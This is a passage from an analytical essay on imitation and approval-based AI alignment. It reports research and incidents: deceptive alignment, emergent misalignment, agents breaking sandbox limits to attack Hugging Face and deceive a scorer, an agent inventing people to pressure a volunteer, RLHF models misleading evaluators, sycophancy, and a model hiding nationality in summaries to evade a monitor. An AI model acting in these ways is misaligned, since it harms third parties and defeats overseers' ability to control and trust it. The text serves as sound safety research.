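times as likely. At *β* = 0.1 that is almost exactly 10, the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. A developer who keeps the KL penalty can therefore recover most of the quantilizer's protection by ignoring how large the rewards are. The system then can't tell a slightly better answer from a vastly better one, which is acceptable if the size of the reward wasn't trustworthy anyway.

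Another approach lowers the scores of answers that look unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), as *n* grew, ordinary best-of-*n* first improved and then declined on GSM8K, while the version with this penalty kept improving. The penalty suits mathematics problems whose correct solutions look fairly typical, but it could hurt performance on tasks where the best answer is unusual.

### Many choices in a row

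Most of this evidence concerns single answers, where the designers can limit how far the whole output departs from human text. A long task has more steps that can go wrong. Suppose each of 100 steps has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a harmful mistake that the reward model scores highly. An imitator makes at least one such mistake in 9.5% of tasks. Using best-of-10 at every step raises this to 63%, even though no step is more than ten times as risky as before.

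Choosing among complete attempts at a task doesn't necessarily help. If the reward model always scores attempts containing one of these mistakes higher than attempts without one, choosing the best of ten also gives a 63% chance of getting a mistake. A cap of ten is reassuring when harm occurs in one in 1,000 attempts, but much less so when it already occurs in almost one in ten.

Cohen and colleagues also lengthened their teacher's conversations without increasing the total KL limit, so the agent could diverge less per token on average. The share of silent replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and increased with a limit of 20. Once the agent had used part of its limit to establish the pattern, a longer conversation gave it more time to continue. They advised developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

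Robots also make many choices in a row. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that when a robot's control system considered more candidate actions, it increasingly chose ones whose predicted scores were too high. The paper counts every attempt in which the robot breaks a safety constraint at any point, a stricter test than averaging the quality of its actions.

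For single answers, modest selection with a hard cap has the best support, and a good reward model can make even thousands of draws useful. A KL penalty has no comparable safe range. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a KL divergence of 10 nats over a few hundred tokens was enough to make a teacher noticeably worse. For long tasks, a cap protects people only if the reference model would rarely do serious harm during the whole task, and a low rate of bad answers to single questions doesn't establish that.

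## Do models trained from human text avoid acts that a human would not take?

How often a model does serious harm depends partly on whose behaviour it has learned. Christiano's copycat predicted one user's behaviour, so the promise that it would do nothing the user wouldn't do had a clear meaning. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, some of them criminals, and from fiction whose characters do things their authors never would.

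The promise can therefore mean that the model does only what some human might do or, more strictly, only what the typical author of its training text would do. The early proposals needed the strictest version, in which the model does only what its own overseer would do, because they relied on that overseer being trustworthy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one engineer in 1,000 would sign a machine's safety certificate without inspecting the machine. A perfect imitator of the whole profession would do this for about ten of every 10,000 certificates. Some engineer would have signed each of those ten without an inspection, but neither a typical engineer nor a careful overseer would have signed any of them.

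The imitator also responds to clues about who is writing. If the text so far includes a remark that careless engineers make 50 times as often as careful ones, the chance that it signs without an inspection rises from 0.1% to about 5%. It is still predicting people accurately, but careless engineers now make up a larger share of the mixture it predicts.

### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter defend imitation on the loosest reading. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell from one. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome has to justify every step of the argument very carefully.

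This argument is only about extinction. An imitator could satisfy it and still commit fraud, because people commit fraud.

Most of the objections they consider involve a planning process that arises inside the imitator and takes control of it. One is Krueger's worry that an imitator might learn to plan without human limits. For example, a system that learned from people booking cheap flights might learn the rule "get the lowest price" and break into the airline's computers to get it.

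Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to predict all of its training data. A model in which people act like perfect optimizers when they book flights, and like people otherwise, is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. The data also contradict the idea that people are perfect optimizers. People who spend hours agonizing over the wording of a paper, or who manufacture ever smaller computer chips, try very hard, but they don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed.

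*Deceptive alignment*, an idea from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is harder to rule out by looking at data. In this scenario, the network contains a subagent with its own goals. The subagent works out that it is in training and imitates people well so that training will leave it unchanged. It behaves exactly like an honest imitator until developers deploy the system, then pursues its own goals.

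Cohen and Hutter have two answers to this. The first is that the subagent's choices during training affect only the prediction in progress, so it doesn't need to think of itself as part of a world that continues afterwards. If it doesn't expect a later opportunity, it has no reason to wait for one.

Their other answer is that the subagent couldn't protect itself even if it had the right beliefs. Some other part of the network has to predict what the human would do, and during training the subagent only ever approves that prediction. Cohen and Hutter write, "A rock could do that." Training keeps adjusting the network to predict better, so it should gradually replace the subagent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. The subagent can't steer these adjustments, because training penalizes any choice except approving the prediction.

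They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. It depends on the network's design, and it becomes more complicated if the subagent shares parameters with the part that predicts people.

Fiction may be a more practical concern for models trained on text. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to believe it is the AI in a story about an AI takeover, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that it would then write what a human novelist would write, and novelists don't know how to take over the world. But novelists can write a character who lies to a colleague or leaks a password, and an AI agent with an email account could do both.

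### What critics still dispute

Critics point out that history is little guide to what people would do with powers that nobody has ever had. Some people would probably take control of everyone else if they suddenly could, and a good imitator might do the same. This objection weakens the claim that imitators would not seize control more than the claim that they would not cause extinction, since even a tyrant usually wants people to rule. One defender added that there would be many imitators, each limited by the others, and that none would become all-powerful overnight.

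Imitation also may not be able to produce the most useful systems. It may capture what a person knows at one moment but not how they learn over weeks or months. If so, developers who want an AI scientist will add some other kind of training, and arguments about pure imitation won't apply to the resulting system.

Cohen and Hutter also assume that an advanced imitator imitates well. Cohen and colleagues showed in their work on the KL penalty that an imitator can give a small probability to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. These positions are compatible, because such behaviour stays rare unless reinforcement learning makes it common.

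Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents a serious extinction risk when developers train them to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat such agents differently from imitators. Cohen and colleagues classify all the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents built on top of a predictor. So even if the case for imitation is right, it doesn't establish that those models are safe.

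### Imitating the wrong person

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show that a small amount of bad training can change a model's general behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took models that normally behaved well and *fine-tuned* them, or trained them further, on programs with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then responded to general questions in toxic and harmful ways. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

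Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended this at OpenAI. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and then asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

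Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

One possible explanation for this is that the model infers whether the author is malicious. Suppose one author in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious author writes insecure code ten times as often as an honest one. The chance that the author is malicious is then about 1% after one insecure program, 50% after three, and 99.9% after six. A good predictor would then predict malicious behavior from this author on other subjects too. Insecure code written for a security class does not suggest malice, since honest teachers also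 write insecure examples.

What Wang and colleagues found inside GPT-4o fits this idea, although fine-tuning doesn't literally perform the calculation. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. They linked one of the ten features with the strongest control over misalignment to a "toxic persona", and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned reasoning models.

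Wang and colleagues also varied the kind of training:

| Further training | Result |
|---|---|
| Imitating bad advice | Broad misalignment |
| Imitating bad advice, starting from a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards bad advice | Broad misalignment |
| Imitating natural data written by people | Broad misalignment only if the trained model is slightly incoherent or the original was slightly misaligned |
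| Cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

The reinforcement learning result is informative because a reward is a single number, which describes a character far less fully than thousands of written answers do. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may draw on a representation the model already had. If so, the malicious character probably comes from human text, and further training only has to select it.

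Most of the answers in these experiments would pass the loosest test, which is whether any human would give them, because some people do recommend robbing banks. The typical author would not give these answers, and the researchers who ran the training certainly would not.

Later findings differ on how common the problem is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned in a single area. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its area eight times. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after medical training, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Misalignment was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more affected, so results from small models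 may understate the danger.

The damage is also fairly easy to prevent or undo, at least when someone is looking for it. In the study of 12 models, the models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues used 200 examples of good behaviour to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

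Choosing better human text for pretraining doesn't ensure that a model will still behave like the people it learned from after fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different text about AI. Two of them, one trained on extra favourable text and one with some text filtered out, began with the lowest rates of misaligned behaviour. But all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no pretraining mixture consistently did better than the others.

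### The attack on Hugging Face

The experiments above mostly measure what models write. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company during a test at OpenAI. The task was to exploit a software flaw and bring back some data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Many of them found ways around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they broke into the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data without being directed by a human.

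Impossible tasks were an important cause of the attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents soon worked out how to fake the proof of success, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that most agents joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. In OpenAI's version of the test, the scorer did not check how agents obtained the proof, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

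Some agents recognized that they were exceeding their task. One paused, reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Other agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

People have done similar things. Students steal exam answers, criminals break into companies, and employees sometimes go along with a group against their own judgement. The agents therefore did the kind of thing that some humans might do, although few human groups could coordinate 700 intruders within days.

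The agents look worse when compared with a typical person. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But we would consider it extraordinary if even 1% of an ordinary company's staff responded to an impossible assignment by attacking another company. The agents also clearly did something their overseer would not have done, since OpenAI had set up the restrictions they evaded.

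Despite the scale of the attack, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans rather than the automated scorer (Greenblatt, 2026). An internal research model did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also used in the test, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

These findings have limits. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

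### The British test runs

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller but similar incidents in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge by agents running on seven models. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
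|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave in general. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, because some later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

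In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI had made misbehaviour easier by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' misuse filters, and not specifically telling the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents misbehaved even in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour.

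AISI also couldn't be sure when an agent knew that it was dealing with real people, which matters for any comparison with human behaviour. Someone who invents a false identity in a training exercise is following the rules, and a model that mistakes a real situation for an exercise may be imitating that person accurately. But the volunteer is no better off, and an overseer would want the agent to check whether the situation was real before it acted.

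### Imitation or reinforcement?

Developers had trained these systems with a great deal of reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. The incidents are therefore evidence against the hope that the combined training produces systems that do only what their overseers would do. They are much weaker evidence about a system trained only by imitation.

OpenAI's investigation gives some reason to blame the rewards. It describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often, and serious cases of unauthorized communication increased sharply.

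This compares a model with its own earlier versions, which helps because they share the same pretraining. Still, a rising rate doesn't show where a behaviour began, since reward can only strengthen something the model already does. The message boards seem to have started on 12 May, during training, when an agent left a note asking whether anyone had found a file it was missing. OpenAI believes that agents generalized from other tasks where they were allowed to work together. A person might well leave such a note, but would probably stop long before joining an attack on another company.

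A more direct test would give the same tasks, tools and instructions to a pretrained model and to a version later trained with rewards. This would be difficult to do fairly, because a pretrained model that lost track of a long task after a few steps might behave well only because it lacked persistence. Persistence was part of the problem in July, when agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. After the incident, METR called for independent investigations of this kind of misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to determine, among other things, whether particular reinforcement-learning runs caused it.

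Wang and colleagues had changed a model's character by training it on a few thousand examples, but the setting also matters. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 without any retraining. The copycat's guarantee was supposed to hold in every situation, because the person it copied would bring the same values to each one.

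The strongest evidence about imitation itself comes from a fine-tuning experiment in which GPT-4o learned only to copy bad answers and became worse in unrelated areas, although it had already gone through other training. Cohen and Hutter may be right that a highly capable pure imitator would not cause human extinction, and nothing in the 2026 incidents contradicts them. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not pure imitators, because developers had trained them further to give them abilities that imitation had not supplied.

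## Can overseers still judge what they approve?

Christiano wrote in *Act based agents* that if people can't see how an act-based agent's action helps them achieve their goals, "that action doesn't get taken". This would be true of an agent that acts only on approval and has an overseer who refuses to approve anything puzzling, but not of a system that learns from results. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. AlphaGo had learned by winning games, so it could play the move without anyone's approval.

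The claim also fails if overseers approve of things they only think they understand. Christiano wanted users to be "within striking distance" of their machines, but people have been fooled by things much simpler than a strange Go move.

### Rewarding what looks right

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced Christiano and colleagues' work with short video clips, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters understood grasping, but they couldn't judge depth from a single camera angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a guide.

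That repair was possible because someone noticed the trick. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied errors that are harder to notice. They used RLHF to train one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people check each model's outputs from before and after the training.

For the reading task, 35 evaluators hired online had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could see the passage and the model's choice and argument. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests of their own. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

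| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

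The reading model learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing but invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled programs that people found hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which were usually simple. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

These results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passages. They scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but couldn't check whether the argument was true. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer either, because the code cut the passages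 so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the necessary information.

Chandna and colleagues repaired both faults in the experiment with the general reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original experiment. When they put the two faults back but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

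Wen replied that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids.

Wen and colleagues produced models that misled people, but their experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary training does so. The repaired version of the experiment fits Christiano's condition that the overseer must know what the AI knows. When both the language model and the reward model had the full passage, training on approval made the answers more accurate.

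### Flattery

An overseer can also approve of an answer because it is pleasant. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour called *sycophancy*. OpenAI blamed the combination of several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the release.

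Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has led real products to mislead people, but they consider the evidence weaker for training on paid annotators' ratings. An annotator judges an answer to someone else's question, while a user may be rating praise of their own business plan. Christiano's act-based agents were meant to serve their own users, which puts them closer to the riskier case of user ratings, although he wanted them to seek the approval a person would give on reflection.

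Measurements of sycophancy vary widely with the method. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Gemma 2 27B picked the user's answer 59.7% of the time, and Qwen 3 32B 84% of the time. Gemma's figure is fairly low, since random choice would score 50%. These figures don't distinguish flattery from agreement, because a model might have picked the same answer without knowing the user's opinion. Both models are open and far smaller than the leading ones.

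Another method is to challenge an answer and see whether the model abandons it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and others in which just asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. But a changed answer isn't always worse, because the first may have been wrong. The audit also cites evidence that models react quite differently to users' questions than to their assertions. It warns that many benchmarks rely on an AI judge that nobody has compared with human perceptions of sycophancy, which leaves researchers with an oversight problem of their own.

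### Approval before the results are in

Flattery can succeed in a single answer, but other tricks need preparation, such as choosing an easy test and then passing it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method designed to prevent these multi-step tricks, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. If an episode has *T* steps, the training at step *i* aims to raise the first sum below, while MONA aims to raise only the second:

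$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \cdots + r_T, \qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}.$$

Here *r^I* is the immediate reward and *r^A* is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer considers sensible. It gains nothing from preparation that increases only later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on invented loan applications. A language model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. A second model read the whole summary and penalized any direct or indirect reference to nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary.

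The researchers designed the data to create an incentive for dishonesty. The right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but it matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. An honest summary could therefore lead to the right decision about 70% of the time, and a summary with a hidden clue could do so every time.

Suppose a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the monitor misses the clue. Under ordinary training, the honest summary earns an expected 0.7 and the coded one earns 1, so training favours the coded one. MONA doesn't pass the second step's reward back to the first. Both summaries get the same score from the monitor, so training doesn't favour the coded one.

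The results largely matched this prediction. Ordinary training produced better decisions than cash flow alone allows, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored roughly as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on its score.

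The code was in the tone of the summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was described as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was described as English. Someone who read only one of these summaries would have little reason to object.

In this task, MONA made about 70% of decisions correctly, out of a possible 100%. The designers wanted to give up the extra accuracy because it came from discrimination. In another task, where the model wrote tests for its own programs, MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs. MONA would lose real performance in a case like AlphaGo's strange move, which an overseer would probably have rated poorly.

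In the loan experiment, the protection came mostly from cutting the link between the two steps, and the approval itself contributed little. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. They think the model was already disinclined to mention it.

### How close MONA comes to approval-direction

Farquhar and colleagues describe Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target, which they made testable. The main similarity is that the overseer rates an action without waiting to see what it leads to. In one variation, they dropped this condition and scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and checking the result. The hidden code came back, because a summary with the right tone still led the copy to better decisions.

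MONA can also do better than imitation. For example, a chess expert could rate each possible move by how well the game would go if the expert played every later move. A program that picks the highest-rated move would do at least as well as the expert, because the expert's own choice is among the options. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the expert's ratings are accurate.

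MONA differs from Christiano's proposal in two ways. It allows an immediate reward from the environment alongside the overseer's judgement, as when the loan model earned a reward for a correct decision. Christiano also wanted approval to govern an agent's internal decisions, whereas MONA changes only the rewards used in training, so a model could still pursue a long plan for reasons it picked up elsewhere.

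MONA also does not stop tricks that fit into one step. A flattering answer still earns approval if the overseer likes it, and so does an action that fools the overseer immediately. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. This is another form of IssaRice's question about what counts as one action.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, which they thought could do only limited damage. They preferred to watch for cheating and correct it. But they expected that approach to stop working as systems improved, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has weakened the case for waiting to use MONA.

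### When the overseer is a model

In MONA's best results, the overseer was close to ideal. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens with a substitute that requires fewer resources. In the task, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
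|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from Farquhar and colleagues' published data. For the third, Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action was part of intended behaviour or cheating, and used the difference as the approval score. The agent never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might produce a competent agent or one that cheats.

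In a 2024 experiment on debate, Khan and colleagues had two AI systems argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate. The stories came from the same collection as those in Wen and colleagues' reading task, so AI help can make a large difference on questions of that kind. But one debater always had the correct answer to defend, and both could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story.

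Misbehaviour is harder to detect when investigators don't know what they are looking for. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a tool for detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. Probes had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but a probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

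An accurate helper can still mislead its overseer if it answers the wrong question. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a bank that uses a prediction market to rate the loan summaries. Traders who spot the hidden nationality will correctly predict that the model will earn a high reward, but they have no reason to mention how. The bank then approves the summary because of the trick it wanted to prevent.

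### Reading the machine's reasoning

Overseers may judge an action better if they can also read the reasoning behind it. Language models often write out their reasoning, and researchers call it *monitorable* when a reader can use it to spot misbehaviour. Such reasoning would give overseers some of the information that researchers working on informed oversight wanted them to have in 2016.

The loan summaries show how training can make the record unreliable. The model developed the hidden code in a standard setup, without anyone suggesting it.

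Penalizing bad reasoning can make it harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software while a scanner checks its outgoing code. If developers use the scanner only to raise an alarm, they will probably catch the agent. If they also use it to lower the agent's reward, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

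Developers therefore must choose between using a monitor to train a model and being able to trust the monitor afterwards. MONA reduces this conflict because compressing the code wouldn't look useful to an overseer and so would earn no extra approval. It can't help if concealment is rewarded within a single step.

### Ideas the overseer has never had

Overseers may be unable to judge a plan even when it is honest and readable. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes imagines an AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology. It considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to stand for an idea that no human has had yet. The AI's learned copy of its supervisor can't evaluate this plan, because the supervisor wouldn't know what the words meant.

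An outside supervisor could wait to see whether the work produced anything, but Byrnes's supervisor has to judge ideas while they are still forming. If the copy rejects everything unfamiliar, the AI can't invent much, although this outcome keeps Christiano's promise to the letter. The copy no longer protects anyone if it approves unfamiliar ideas on trust.

Christiano's answer was bootstrapping, in which earlier AI systems help the supervisor to judge. If the nanotechnology rests on ten new ideas, each understandable to someone who knows the ones before it, a judge that learns them in order could evaluate the tenth. A copy of the judge that never learned them could not. In *Act based agents*, Christiano expected human and machine abilities to grow together in this way.

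Byrnes thinks this wouldn't work. He doubts that systems built by imitating people can learn how to keep learning, and therefore that they could get far beyond what people already know. A commenter objected that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open mathematical problem, which suggested that arguments against bootstrapping might also rule out things AI can already do. The example isn't decisive, because developers train such models with rewards as well as imitation, and a proof is unusually easy to check.

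The same commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated supervisor understands well enough to repeat the experiments. Any new concept must come from somewhere, so the AI should be able to build it up from familiar ones. If it can't, the supervisor should reject the plan as nonsense. This is sensible for plans that divide into small steps. But it rewards explanations that seem clear, and Wen and colleagues' reading model gave clear explanations for wrong answers.

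Byrnes raises a similar worry in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If people ask an AI for a plan to make superintelligence safe, and its only goal is for them to like the answer in the short term, it will try to convince them whether or not the plan works. Specialists already disagree about which plans are sound, so some of them must have found a bad one convincing.

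Byrnes himself hopes that approval can apply to an agent's character instead of its technical ideas. In his example, someone admires an honest person who needn't understand the admirer's work. An AI with a similar attachment to its supervisor's standards could refuse to deceive people about nanotechnology that the supervisor doesn't understand. Its honesty would not show whether the nanotechnology was safe. Another commenter pointed out that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, no feedback corrects it. Byrnes offers the idea as a starting point for research and says he has no plan for building such an AI.
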